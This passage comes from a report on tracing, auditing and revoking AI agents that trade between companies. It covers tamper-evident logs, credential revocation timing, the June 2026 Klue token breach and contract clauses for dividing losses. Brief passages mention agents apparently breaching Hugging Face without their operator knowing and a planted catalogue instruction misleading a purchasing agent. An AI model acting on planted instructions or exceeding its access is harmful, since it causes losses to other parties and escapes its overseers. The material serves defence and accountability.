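A and C don't exchange messages, so they have no receipts from each other. If the lorry never comes, B can show A the receipt that C's agent signed for the booking, and A can check the signature with C's public key. A can match the booking to its own order by the trace number that all three companies use.

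### When nobody knows whose agent it was

Receipts tie an action to an organisation only when the agent identifies itself. An operator may not know what its own agents have done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI did not realise in July 2026 that its agents were responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, until four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

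When an agent uses a stolen credential, the victim's log shows the credential owner's name. The victim can also record the time, the network address and what the agent did, but may be unable to link these to the agent's operator. The operator can supply that link if it logs every outgoing connection its agents make and the agents can't bypass or edit the log. Comparing the two sets of records can then take minutes. Someone at the operator has to think to look, though, so a company that runs agents should have a contact whom outsiders can ask whether a connection came from one of its agents.

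### Spot-checking the other side's log

If its contract with B allows it, A can check whether B's log is complete. Comparing every entry would be the surest way, but a random sample is often enough. If a fraction f of A's orders is missing from B's log, each random check finds an order that is present with probability 1 − f. All k checks find nothing wrong with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so

P(at least one missing entry found) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

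If 1% of the entries are missing, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. With a million entries in B's log, each proof is 640 bytes, so 300 proofs take 192 kilobytes. The number of checks needed depends on the share of missing entries and hardly at all on the size of the log.

| Share of entries missing | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
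|---|---|---|
| 5% | Practically certain | About 60 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

A has to draw the sample from its own orders and receipts. If it asked B for a list of entries to check, B would leave the missing ones off the list. B also shouldn't learn in advance which orders A will choose.

Random checks are good at finding a careless partner but likely to miss one that has deleted a single embarrassing order. If A has placed 10,000 orders and B has deleted the record of one, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding the deletion. It makes sense for A to check every large order, every order it has complained about, and a random sample of the rest.

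### What no log can do

A log alone cannot prove that an entry was true when it was written. If B's system records that it shipped 400 bearings but the box was empty, the entry will still pass every check. Birkholz and colleagues say the same in the SCITT standard, where registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it.

Logs can also be incomplete, because companies can refuse to register statements or register only the convenient ones. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a hostile service that won't record what happened, or operators who all conspire. If B and C agreed to leave the same delivery out of their logs, comparing the logs wouldn't reveal the omission.

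Records from parties with opposite interests are the best remedy. C wants to be paid for the delivery and A doesn't want to pay for an empty box, so C's weighing record and A's signed delivery note are stronger evidence together than either company's log alone. Attestation can also help by showing that the approved program wrote the entry. This makes entries harder to fake, but an approved program will still record the wrong weight if the scale is faulty.

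The same caution applies to an agent's stated reasons. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let interaction records include a model's written reasoning where the model exposes it. An investigator can use this reasoning as a lead, and a witnessed log lets them check that nobody has changed the text since it was logged. The log doesn't prove that the model produced the text, or that the text explains why the agent chose part 6206.

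### Keeping other people's secrets out of the log

A good record of what an agent did also shows what its user wanted. Prompts and replies often contain personal data and business secrets, and a public or shared log would expose them to many more people than the original conversation did. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want the log to hold only a hash of the conversation, while the companies keep the text elsewhere.

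A hash on its own doesn't hide data that has few possible values, such as the maximum discount in B's instructions. Log entries contain a lot of this data, including staff numbers and prices. B should protect it in the same way, by hashing each item together with a secret random number. It should store that number with the text, outside the log.

This also helps with requests to delete data. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many situations, but deleting an entry from a Merkle tree would make the log look tampered with. B can instead delete the text and the random number. The hash remains and the tree still passes its checks, but without the random number nobody can test guesses about the text against the hash. B also has to delete both from its backups and ask A and C to delete their copies.

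The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for data that a company needs to defend a legal claim or must keep by law. Whether a leftover hash still counts as personal data depends on whether anyone can connect it to a person. The safest course is to keep names, addresses and free text out of the log from the start.

#### What the links reveal

Even a log of hashes reveals when something happened. For example, a competitor who sees that B registered three times as many statements in May as in April can guess that B's business is growing.

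The trace number is more revealing. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the information that travels with a request can show roughly how large the whole task is, who took part earlier and how the steps fit together. C might learn, for example, that A asked four other suppliers for quotes. For consumers' agents, the trace number also adds to the tracking risk that Flanagan describes.

An investigator needs the same links, so removing them altogether would defeat the purpose of keeping the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two compromises. B can replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless number before it passes the request to C, and keep a private note of what it stands for. A can instead encrypt the trace number so that only a chosen auditor can read it. With either method, C can carry out the delivery without learning about A's other quotes, and an auditor can still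 reconstruct the whole purchase if it goes wrong.

### How long to keep the records

A's agent signs its order with a certificate that lasts an hour, but a dispute about the order may begin eight months later. Many programs would then reject the signature because the certificate has expired. To show that the signature was valid when the order was signed, B needs the old certificate, the issuing key that A used then, and evidence that the order existed before the certificate expired. A witnessed tree head from that hour provides this evidence. Companies should therefore keep old public keys and tree heads for as long as they keep the records that depend on them.

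Most records should last at least as long as either side can bring a claim under the contract, which is often several years, but some can be deleted sooner. B could delete the agents' conversations after a year, unless there is a dispute, and keep the signed orders, receipts and hashes until the last claim has expired. The hashes and tree heads take up so little space that there is hardly any reason to delete them early.

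The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system's provider and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

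An agent that buys bearings is probably not a high-risk system, but one that A uses to select job applicants probably is, since the act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Even for high-risk systems, the logging articles don't expressly require a hash chain or witnesses, so an ordinary file that an administrator can edit might satisfy them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for a commercial dispute. Companies that connect their agents should treat the act's requirements as a minimum and decide for themselves what evidence they would want.

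### A common format for tracing agents

The companies' logs are hard to compare if each uses its own fields and its own way of describing authority. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a meeting to discuss a new working group on this problem (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Kühlewind argued that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happens, but that companies have no common way to connect the parts. They therefore struggle to establish who started an action, under which authority, and how permissions changed along the way. Reece found a similar gap in tokens, which were designed for a single trust domain and a few steps of delegation.

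The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but the topic got a session at IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. In this "birds of a feather" session, participants discuss whether there is enough interest and a clear enough problem to justify a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It set aside time for the difference between logging and auditing, for privacy, and for three uses: consumers' agents, agents that set up cloud services for a company, and audits of spoken and written conversations. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible group.

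Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF, and its field names are placeholders. A, B and C can't wait for a standard if their agents are already trading, but they can agree now on one trace number for each purchase, one hash function, the exact bytes that go into each hash, and the form of a receipt. The exact bytes matter because if A's software writes the price as "18000" and B's as "18,000.00", the hashes will differ and unaltered logs will look as if someone had tampered with them.

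## Withdrawing trust from an agent or a partner

Suppose A and B compare their logs and find eleven orders that were validly signed with the key of A's purchasing agent but are missing from A's records. Someone has probably copied the key. B has to shut that person out without stopping more of A's business than necessary. The usual tool is revocation, declaring a credential invalid before it expires.

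### How wide to cut

| B stops accepting | How | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One token | B's authorisation server cancels it | One task, until the agent gets another token |
| One agent | B blocks its name, and A stops renewing its certificate | All of that agent's purchases |
| One software build | B removes its reference value | Every agent that runs the build, including those nobody has attacked |
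| One partner | B deletes A's public keys and cancels all of A's tokens | All trade between the two companies' agents |
| One certificate authority | B deletes the authority's public key | Requests from every company that relies on that authority alone |

When a key is stolen, B has to block enough that the thief can't use it to get a new credential that B would accept. A thief with the agent's private key can request a new token as soon as B cancels the old one, so B has to block the agent. A thief with A's issuing key can certify a new agent, `a.example/purchasing-agent/4822`, a minute after B blocks number 4821, so B has to reject everything from A until A has replaced that key.

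Withdrawing trust from a partner doesn't automatically revoke every credential its agents hold. If B deletes A's keys but forgets to revoke the tokens that B's own server issued to A's agent that morning, those tokens keep working, because B's systems check them with B's key.

### How long a thief keeps access

If a stolen credential works until someone notices the theft, the thief has access for

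exposure = D + N + max(L, R)

D is the time until someone detects the theft, and N is the time it takes to tell the partner. L is the remaining life of any token the partner can't cancel, and R is the delay before the partner's systems load a new list of revoked credentials. The longer of L and R usually determines when the thief loses access, because a thief often holds both kinds of credential and keeps access until the last one stops working. A single token that is on the list stops working after the shorter of the two. If the thief can keep renewing tokens until the list is loaded, access can last for R plus L.

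Suppose a thief copies a token from A's agent, A notices after two days, and A needs four hours to reach the right person at B. B's server deletes refresh tokens from its own storage, so R is zero.

| What the thief copied | Access if nobody notices | Access if A notices after two days |
|---|---|---|
| An access token that lasts five minutes | At most 5 minutes | At most 5 minutes |
| A 90-day refresh token that yields five-minute access tokens | Up to 90 days | About 52 hours and 5 minutes |

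The short lifetime protects A well in the first case, where the token expires long before anyone notices, but makes little difference in the second. There, access tokens that lasted an hour would add only 55 minutes to the 52 hours, whereas detecting the theft after one hour instead of two days would cut the total to about five hours. A thief who stays on the machine at D doesn't need a refresh token, so B has to block the agent until D has removed the intruder.

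Some servers make theft easier to detect by replacing the refresh token each time a program uses it. If the thief and the real agent both present the same token, the second use shows that someone copied it, and the server can cancel the whole series.

Cancelling a token can also take longer than it seems. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft that expired in August, describes how an outside party could ask an authorisation server to cancel all of a user's tokens. The server must cancel the refresh tokens, but cancelling access tokens is optional. Its success reply means only that it has started the process. Many access tokens are self-contained, so B's order system can accept one by checking its signature, without checking with the server that it is still valid. A should therefore wait until the last access token has expired before it treats the thief as locked out.

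### Ways to pass on a revocation

| Method | How B learns of a revocation | If the channel fails | What B can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | B fetches a signed list, say every hour | B's copy lacks the latest revocations | Use the old list until its stated expiry, then hold orders |
| Online status check | B asks the issuer about each credential on arrival | B gets no answer | Show catalogue prices but hold orders |
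| Short-lived credentials without revocation | B doesn't, and waits for them to expire | A's agents can't renew their certificates and soon lose access | Refuse expired certificates without exception |
| Shared event signals | The issuer sends B a message at once | B hears nothing, as on a quiet day | Test the channel often, and hold orders if a test fails |

Lists are small enough to distribute easily. If each token takes one bit, a list for a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression. An online check is more current, but B's business then depends on A's status server, and A can see each time B receives a request.

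For years, web browsers checked online whether a site's certificate had been revoked, and usually accepted the certificate if they got no answer. If they had rejected it, one broken server at a certificate authority could have made thousands of sites unreachable. But accepting it meant that an attacker who could block the check could keep using a revoked certificate. If B instead refused every request when it got no answer, an attacker could stop its trade by flooding the status server. B can do as it does when its policy engine is down, and keep showing catalogue prices while holding back anything that could do more harm.

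#### Signals between organisations

With shared signals, A can tell B about the copied key without waiting for B to ask. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced that three specifications for this became final in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework delivers the messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and the third covers changes to accounts. A's identity service could send B a signed "session revoked" event that names the agent, and B's software could end the session and cancel the agent's tokens within seconds.

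*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) defines the minimum that products need to work together. The sender can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can collect them. The profile isn't final. In September, the working group decided to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

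The main danger is that B may take silence from a broken channel to mean that nothing has been revoked. The draft *OpenID Shared Signals Framework 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) lets the receiver request a test event to check whether the channel works. It also distinguishes between a paused stream, whose events the sender keeps for later, and a disabled one, whose events are lost, so B may never hear about a revocation sent while the stream was disabled. The February notes in *WG Meeting* (OpenID Shared Signals Working Group, 2026) record that receivers learn about changes but cannot request the current status. B therefore needs a list or a status check as well.

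False revocation signals can also do harm, because anyone who can send them to B in A's name can stop A's purchases. Parecki therefore recommends giving the sender a credential that can only revoke tokens. Each sender should also be able to revoke only its own users' tokens.

### Klue, June 2026

A breach at the market intelligence company Klue shows how these delays add up. Klue's product was an ordinary software integration that combined information about competitors with the sales records its customers kept in Salesforce.

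According to Huntress (2026), a security company among the victims, the intruder got in with a credential that Klue had created to test an integration and then abandoned. BetaKit reports that the credential dated from a limited pilot in 2022. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that the intruder used a GitHub access token, presumably the same credential, and that the investigators found no evidence of how the intruder had obtained it. The intruder used it to add code to Klue's integration service, and this code collected customers' access and refresh tokens.

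Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) puts the earliest activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. The intruder's scripts then queried customers' Salesforce accounts for about 24 hours, according to *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026), a report from the security company ReliaQuest. The scripts sent almost a thousand queries in 15 minutes to at least one account. Salesforce returns up to 2,000 records per request, so those queries could have yielded nearly two million records before anyone read an alert.

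Accounts differ on who noticed first, but the evidence for Salesforce is stronger. Klue's summary credits Salesforce, which warned Klue on 12 June. Poireault credited ReliaQuest in a news report ten days later, but McCabe and Feminella write only that ReliaQuest gave Klue its findings before publishing them. They also say that ReliaQuest didn't use Klue, although Poireault counted ReliaQuest among the victims.

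Klue says that it shut down the affected part of its service and replaced the OAuth credentials on the morning of Salesforce's warning. According to Datadog's timeline, Klue removed Salesforce access on 12 June but did not revoke all customers' tokens until 13 June. If Datadog is right, tokens for other services may have worked for up to a day longer. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026), dated 17 June, announced that Salesforce had disabled the connection from its side but did not give the time. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that Gong, another connected service, did the same. After the Drift thefts, Salesforce had also removed the Drift app from its marketplace, according to its *Security Advisory* on that case.

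Customers learned of the incident days apart. The password manager company LastPass heard on 12 June. Huntress describes a general alert on 13 June that didn't say which customers were affected, and its staff began to receive extortion emails on 16 June. Klue notified Autodesk (2026), which turned out to be unaffected, the same day. OneTrust (2026) first said it had identified the activity on 17 June, but later dated its containment to 12 June, possibly referring to the cut at Klue. Klue's first public account came after several security companies had published theirs, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026).

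The late notices probably didn't prolong the thefts, because Klue could cancel the tokens without its customers' help. They did delay the customers' own investigations and warnings. Detection took most of the time in the formula, and by then the intruder had copied the data.

Klue disabled its connections to nine services, including Zoom and Slack, for all customers. But Huntress warns that disabling an integration may leave open sessions that the intruder has already started, and advises companies to consider ending those too. McCabe and Feminella add that resetting a password is not enough while the refresh token still works.

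Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) compares the Klue case with the Drift and Gainsight cases, and explains that such misuse often looked exactly like the integration's normal traffic. But Datadog found bursts of failed requests where the scripts had asked for too much data or for tables the account couldn't read. B could watch for similar bursts.

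Agent connections are set up the same way, with D storing other companies' tokens as Klue did. An agent that chooses its own steps also sends less regular requests than an ordinary integration, so misuse may be harder to spot. This makes limits that apply before anyone notices a theft, such as B's daily cap on records, especially valuable.

### Expelling a member of a federation

Removing a shared issuer affects many companies that have done nothing wrong. Browser makers have faced this problem with certificate authorities and have handled it in two ways.

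In 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days of the discovery, and Dutch government websites that used its certificates had to replace them quickly. Nobody could be sure which of its certificates were genuine, so a slower removal would have left users exposed.

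Google acted more slowly against Entrust, an authority that it said had repeatedly failed to meet its standards. In June 2024, it announced that its Chrome browser would reject new Entrust certificates from November. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, and website owners had more than four months to find another authority. Chrome applied the cut-off using the date in the signed promise from a Certificate Transparency log, because Entrust could have backdated the issue date in the certificate.

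The trade association that acts as trust anchor for A, B and C could expel C in the same way:

1. It announces a cut-off date 30 days ahead.
2. After that date, members refuse new bookings from C's agents. The date on which a booking entered a witnessed log decides whether it is new.
3. C completes the bookings it accepted earlier, with credentials that work only for those deliveries.
4. When the last delivery is complete, members delete C's keys.

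If a thief has C's issuing key, the association should skip the waiting period, and the contract's notice period shouldn't prevent this. C's genuine deliveries can continue by phone until it has a new key. Members who exchanged keys directly with C also have to delete C's keys, because expulsion from the federation doesn't affect those direct links.

Website owners could buy a certificate elsewhere within a day, but A may not find another carrier for heavy machine parts so quickly. An association that wants to be able to expel members needs to know in advance which of them the others can't replace.

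### Orders and tokens already on their way

Revocation stops new requests but doesn't undo old ones. If A revokes its purchasing agent at 10:20, B's system has already saved order 7731.

| State of the order | What B and C can do |
|---|---|
| Still waiting at B's gateway | Refuse it |
| Saved, but not shipped | Hold it until a person at A confirms or cancels it |
| On the lorry | Ask A's staff whether to deliver or turn back |
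| Delivered | Use the logs to settle whether A has to pay |

The person at A needs a credential that doesn't depend on the revoked agent. Otherwise, revoking the agent to lock out the thief would also stop A from cancelling the thief's orders.

Authority that the agent has already passed on is harder to withdraw. B's and C's servers issued tokens 2 and 3, so cancelling token 1 at A doesn't cancel those. A has to tell B, and B has to tell C. If each message takes an hour, C finds out after two hours. That delay hardly matters for a token that expires in ten minutes, but it does for one that stays valid all week to cover a delivery. The shared trace number helps B and C find the tokens that came from A's original task.

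If B is the compromised company, A can't count on B to forward the message. A and C should therefore have a direct contact for emergencies, even though they normally deal with each other only through B. A could also publish a revocation list that C checks before it sends a lorry.

### Conditions for coming back

While it was still restoring customers' connections, Klue blocked the type of GitHub token that the intruder had used, moved to credentials that expire automatically, added scanning for stray passwords and keys, and brought its logs together so that software could look for anomalies. These measures would make the same attack harder, but the investigators didn't find what exposed the original token, so it may still be there.

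B could readmit a partner's agents once these conditions hold:

- The partner has explained how the intruder got in. If it can't, it has replaced every credential the intruder could have reached, and B keeps the agents' limits low.
- The agents have new keys, generated on clean machines, and B has confirmed the partner's new public keys over a separate channel, such as a phone call to a known number.
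- B has cancelled all the old tokens and ended all the old sessions, and a test with an old token fails.
- The two companies have compared their logs for the whole period of the intrusion and settled every order that appears in only one of them.
- The partner has deleted credentials that nobody uses. Microsoft suggests looking for applications that have been inactive for 90 days or more.
- The agents regain their freedom in stages, as new agents would, and get their old limits back only after a date that both companies have agreed.

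## Writing the agreement between the organisations

Suppose the logs show that A's agent did order part 6206. The order passed every check at B, but A still has 400 bearings that don't fit its machines.

Cryptography can prove that the order was genuine, but it can't determine who should bear the loss. A's agent chose the wrong part. B's agent might have noticed that A had only ever bought part 6205. Someone may have planted a false instruction in an online catalogue, but A is unlikely to find that person. The developer of A's model probably excludes liability for such losses in its terms of use. A and B can agree in a contract how to divide the loss. If they don't, a court will decide under the general law.

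### What the law decides if the contract is silent

In the United States, A would probably have to pay. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, the state's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. A federal law with a similar rule covers New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes only that AI agents can "probably" bind their users, because lawmakers wrote the act's broad definition of an electronic agent long before today's agents existed.

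Under UETA, A can avoid the effect of the order if the two companies had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, A followed it, and B did not but would have caught the mistake if it had. The checks written into the contract can therefore determine who pays. The act applies only to parties that have agreed to do business electronically, so the contract should say that they have.

In Europe, national contract law governs agreements made by AI agents, and courts generally treat a program as a tool of the company that uses it. In a Singapore case, a trading program belonging to the company B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price in 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that they were binding. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer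 had known, since the program only did what the programmer had written. A court would learn much less from this test if an agent chose its own steps.

A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 includes an optional rule for such cases. Under this rule, B can't rely on an action by A's agent if A could not reasonably have expected the action and B knew or should have known that. The rule might release A from an order for 40,000 bearings if A usually buys 400, but probably not from an order for 400 of a similar part. The rule has legal force only in countries that enact it.

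#### Whether there is a gap in liability law

Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. They point out that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. They also write that no production system can show which person authorised the final act after authority has been delegated several times. But their survey of five jurisdictions covers rules on AI identity, labelling and security, and doesn't examine contract or agency law, where an answer on liability is most likely to be.

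Others think the existing law is enough. According to TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that contract law goes by what a party outwardly does rather than what it privately intends. On their view, a company that lets an AI agent make contracts can't escape them by pleading ignorance. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about fares. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

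FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent disputes about whether a contract exists are really about who acted and with what authority. On this view, A and B need good evidence more than new law.

Agency law doesn't fit AI agents neatly. When a human buyer orders more than A allowed, A can sometimes refuse to pay if B should have realised that the buyer lacked the authority. Under US common law, a program can't be an agent because it isn't a person, so A can't be sure of the same defence when its software orders too much. TinyFish describes a 1999 memorandum to the drafters of UETA that addressed this problem. It proposed treating a program's operations as its user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation".

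Otsuka and colleagues are right that hardly any law deals specifically with losses along a chain of agents. The general law still covers losses between A and B, even if neither company likes the outcome. The gap is wider between companies that have no contract with each other. If C's agent leaks A's delivery address, A has to claim through B or prove that C was legally at fault. Similarly, the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no contract with the assistant's user.

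EU law won't fill this gap soon. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. New EU rules on defective products cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, and not for property used only for business, so A can't use them to recover the price of its bearings.

### The clauses and the evidence for each

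A contract can replace these uncertain defaults, but only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping its promises. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of them. B might therefore sign a promise in good faith, unaware that it is already breaking it. So each clause should name a technical fact that either company can check.

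| Clause | What A and B settle | Fact that shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and purposes | Which agents may connect, and what for | The names and permitted actions in B's access rules match the contract's list |
| Power to bind | The largest sum an agent can commit, and who can approve more | The limit in the token, B's running total for the day and the approver's signature |
| Identity | How each company issues and protects credentials | Each running copy has its own certificate, valid for no more than an hour |
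| Changes | How much notice to give of a new model, instructions or tools | The hash in the attestation evidence matches a value announced in time |
| Logs | Who may see which entries, and for how long | Sampled entries have valid proofs against a witnessed tree head |
| Incidents | How fast to warn the other side, and how | The time of the signed warning, compared with the first alert in the sender's log |
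| Subcontracted agents | Whether B may use C and D, and on what terms | The delegation chain in the token and the owner of the attested machine |
| Liability caps | The most each side pays, and the exceptions | Log entries that show which check failed and which orders it affected |
| Suspension and exit | Who may cut the connection, and what happens to open orders and data | A test with an old token fails, and the partner's public keys are gone |

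The list of agents belongs in an annex that both companies can change with a signed message. Otherwise lawyers would have to approve every new agent, and staff would be tempted to connect agents without telling anyone.

The companies can cite a published standard in the identity clause. The September guidelines from NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). They are meant for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but private companies can adopt them by contract. The companies have less to cite for agents' keys, because NIST's concept paper by Booth and colleagues still listed how to issue, update and revoke them as an open question.

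The clause on changes should require B to notify A only of changes that matter to A, such as a new model or a new rule on what B's sales agent may do with drawings. B may edit the agent's instructions every day, and A would soon ignore the notices if it received one for every edit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, similarly recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review, because a change to one agent can affect others that depend on it.

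Liability caps often equal what the customer pays in a year. If A buys parts worth €300,000 a year from B, that cap would easily cover a few bad orders, but A's confidential drawings may be worth far more. A and B could agree on a separate cap of €1 million for leaked drawings. They could also ask their insurers whether their policies cover losses an agent causes. Many legal systems don't let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm.

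Some promises have no good technical proof. B can promise to use A's drawings only for quotes, but no log can prove that nobody at B photographed a screen. For such promises, A has to rely on inspections and penalties, and send as few drawings as possible.

### Three clauses for A and B

The clause on orders has to deal with a valid order for the wrong part. In substance, it could read:

> Orders that carry a valid signature and token from a listed agent bind A, up to a total of €20,000 a day. An order beyond that limit binds A only after a named employee has approved it with their own key. A may cancel an order free of charge until 08:00 on the next working day. After that, A may return unused standard parts within 14 days of delivery for 10% of the price plus freight. If B skipped an agreed check that would have stopped the order, B bears the whole loss.

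B already applies the €20,000 limit to all its customers, so A doesn't have to reveal how much it lets its own agent spend. If A notices the wrong bearings that afternoon, it pays nothing. If it notices on delivery, it pays €1,800 and the freight, and B takes the bearings back. The fee gives A a reason to check part numbers before orders leave, and the last sentence gives B a reason to keep its own checks running.

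A second clause covers changes to B's agent:

> B announces a new model, new tools or new rules for handling customers' data seven days in advance, by publishing a signed reference value. It may install an urgent security fix at once if it publishes the value at the same time and explains the change within 24 hours. If A finds an unannounced version, it may withhold drawings and orders without penalty. B pays for losses of up to €100,000 that follow the unannounced change, unless B shows that the change didn't cause them.

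The end of this clause matters because A could rarely prove the cause. A model's answers vary, so repeating the conversation with the old version wouldn't establish what that version would have done. B is better placed to investigate, since it has both versions and the agent's internal records. B may reasonably ask for a lower cap in return.

Stolen keys need a different division of the loss:

If a company suspects that an agent's key has been stolen, it phones the other company's 24-hour number within four hours and sends a signed revocation. The company receiving the call blocks the agent within 15 minutes. A pays for orders placed with the stolen key that B accepted before the block was due, up to the daily limit and subject to A's rights to cancel and return. B bears the cost of any orders it accepts after that.

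If A needs two days to notice the theft and then uses all four hours, the thief has 52 hours and 15 minutes. That period can include parts of four calendar days, so the thief could place orders worth €80,000. If the companies apply the €20,000 limit to any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day, the thief can order at most €60,000. A can cancel any order whose 08:00 deadline hasn't passed, and can return unused standard parts from the other orders for the 10% fee plus freight.

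US law treats stolen debit cards similarly. Consumers who report the theft within two business days of learning of it are usually liable for at most $50, while those who wait longer may be liable for up to $500, and sometimes more. In both cases, the party that can notice the theft has a reason to report it quickly, and the party that can block the credential has a reason to act on the report.

The contract should also let either company suspend the connection at once, without first proving a breach, and protect it from claims for doing so if it had reasonable grounds. The Cloud Security Alliance wants each agent to have a manual stop that works in under a second. A and B could test their stops every quarter and record the results. For an orderly exit, 30 days' notice would give them time to complete open orders, return or delete data and export any logs they may need.

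### Terms that the law requires

A and B can choose most of these terms freely, but the law requires certain terms for some connections. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with anyone who supplies AI systems, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

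If A builds an agent to select job applicants and uses another company's scoring service in it, the two companies would need such an agreement. They probably wouldn't need one for A's purchasing agent. The requirement falls within the part of the act that EU negotiators agreed to postpone, so it should apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. The requirement concerns compliance and doesn't determine who pays for a bad decision.

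#### Personal data

EU data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When D hosts B's customer records, B is normally the controller and D the processor. They need a contract that covers B's instructions to D, security, deletion and any subcontractors D uses. C, which decides how to organise a delivery, may be a separate controller for the name and phone number of A's warehouse manager. If A and B decide together why and how to use certain data, they are joint controllers and have to divide their duties.

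An agent can change these roles by choosing its own steps. If D's software started using B's customer records for a purpose B had not set, D would count as a controller for that use and take on a controller's duties. The list of purposes in the contract therefore has legal as well as technical effects. A processor must also tell the controller about a data breach without undue delay, and the controller then normally has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the authorities.

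#### Banks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has prescribed much of the contract when a bank buys IT services. The contract must cover where data is held, help with incidents and the right to terminate. For services that support critical or important functions, the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, conditions for subcontracting, and a transition period on exit. A bank that rents an agent to approve payments would need all of this. A bank whose agent only exchanges messages with a customer's agent isn't buying a service from the customer, so these rules may not apply. US bank regulators' 2023 guidance is less prescriptive, but it also leaves the bank responsible for work it outsources.

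#### Singapore's framework and the US initiative

Singapore's framework has the most detailed official advice on contracts for agents of the documents described here. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises companies that use outside agents to set out each side's obligations in the contract, including those on security, performance guarantees and data protection. It also advises them to ask for a separate identity token for each agent and logs of the tools it calls. If a supplier can't offer these, the framework suggests finding another supplier or keeping sensitive data away from the agent. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework gives A a useful list for its negotiations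 with B, but it doesn't include sums or a formula for dividing a loss.

The United States has concentrated on technical standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The results may give companies something better to cite in their contracts, but the initiative itself creates no duties between them.

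### One rulebook for many companies

Fifty companies that all trade with one another would need 1,225 two-party contracts. With a common rulebook, each company signs one agreement with an operator and accepts the same duties towards all the other members. If the rules let members enforce those duties against each other, a company also gains a claim against its partner's partner, which it would lack under separate two-party contracts.

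Organisations have run such rulebooks for years, mostly for people's logins, medical records and card payments.

| Rulebook | Who admits members | Who audits them | Who can expel them | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCommon, for US universities and research | Its operator, Internet2 | Members mostly declare their own compliance | InCommon's steering committee | Few members kept their early statements of practice up to date |
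| eduGAIN, which links national research federations | A steering group of the federations | Each federation checks its own members | The steering group for a federation, and each federation for its own members | Valid logins often failed to give access, and there was no common plan for incidents at first |
| TEFCA, for US health records | The Sequoia Project, under a government contract | The Sequoia Project, for the networks | The Sequoia Project, with government approval where the rules require it | Disputes over who requested records, and why |
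| Card payment networks | The networks admit banks, and banks admit shops | Approved assessors for large shops, mostly self-assessment for small ones | The network for a bank, and the bank for a shop | Thieves stole card data from companies that had passed their audits |

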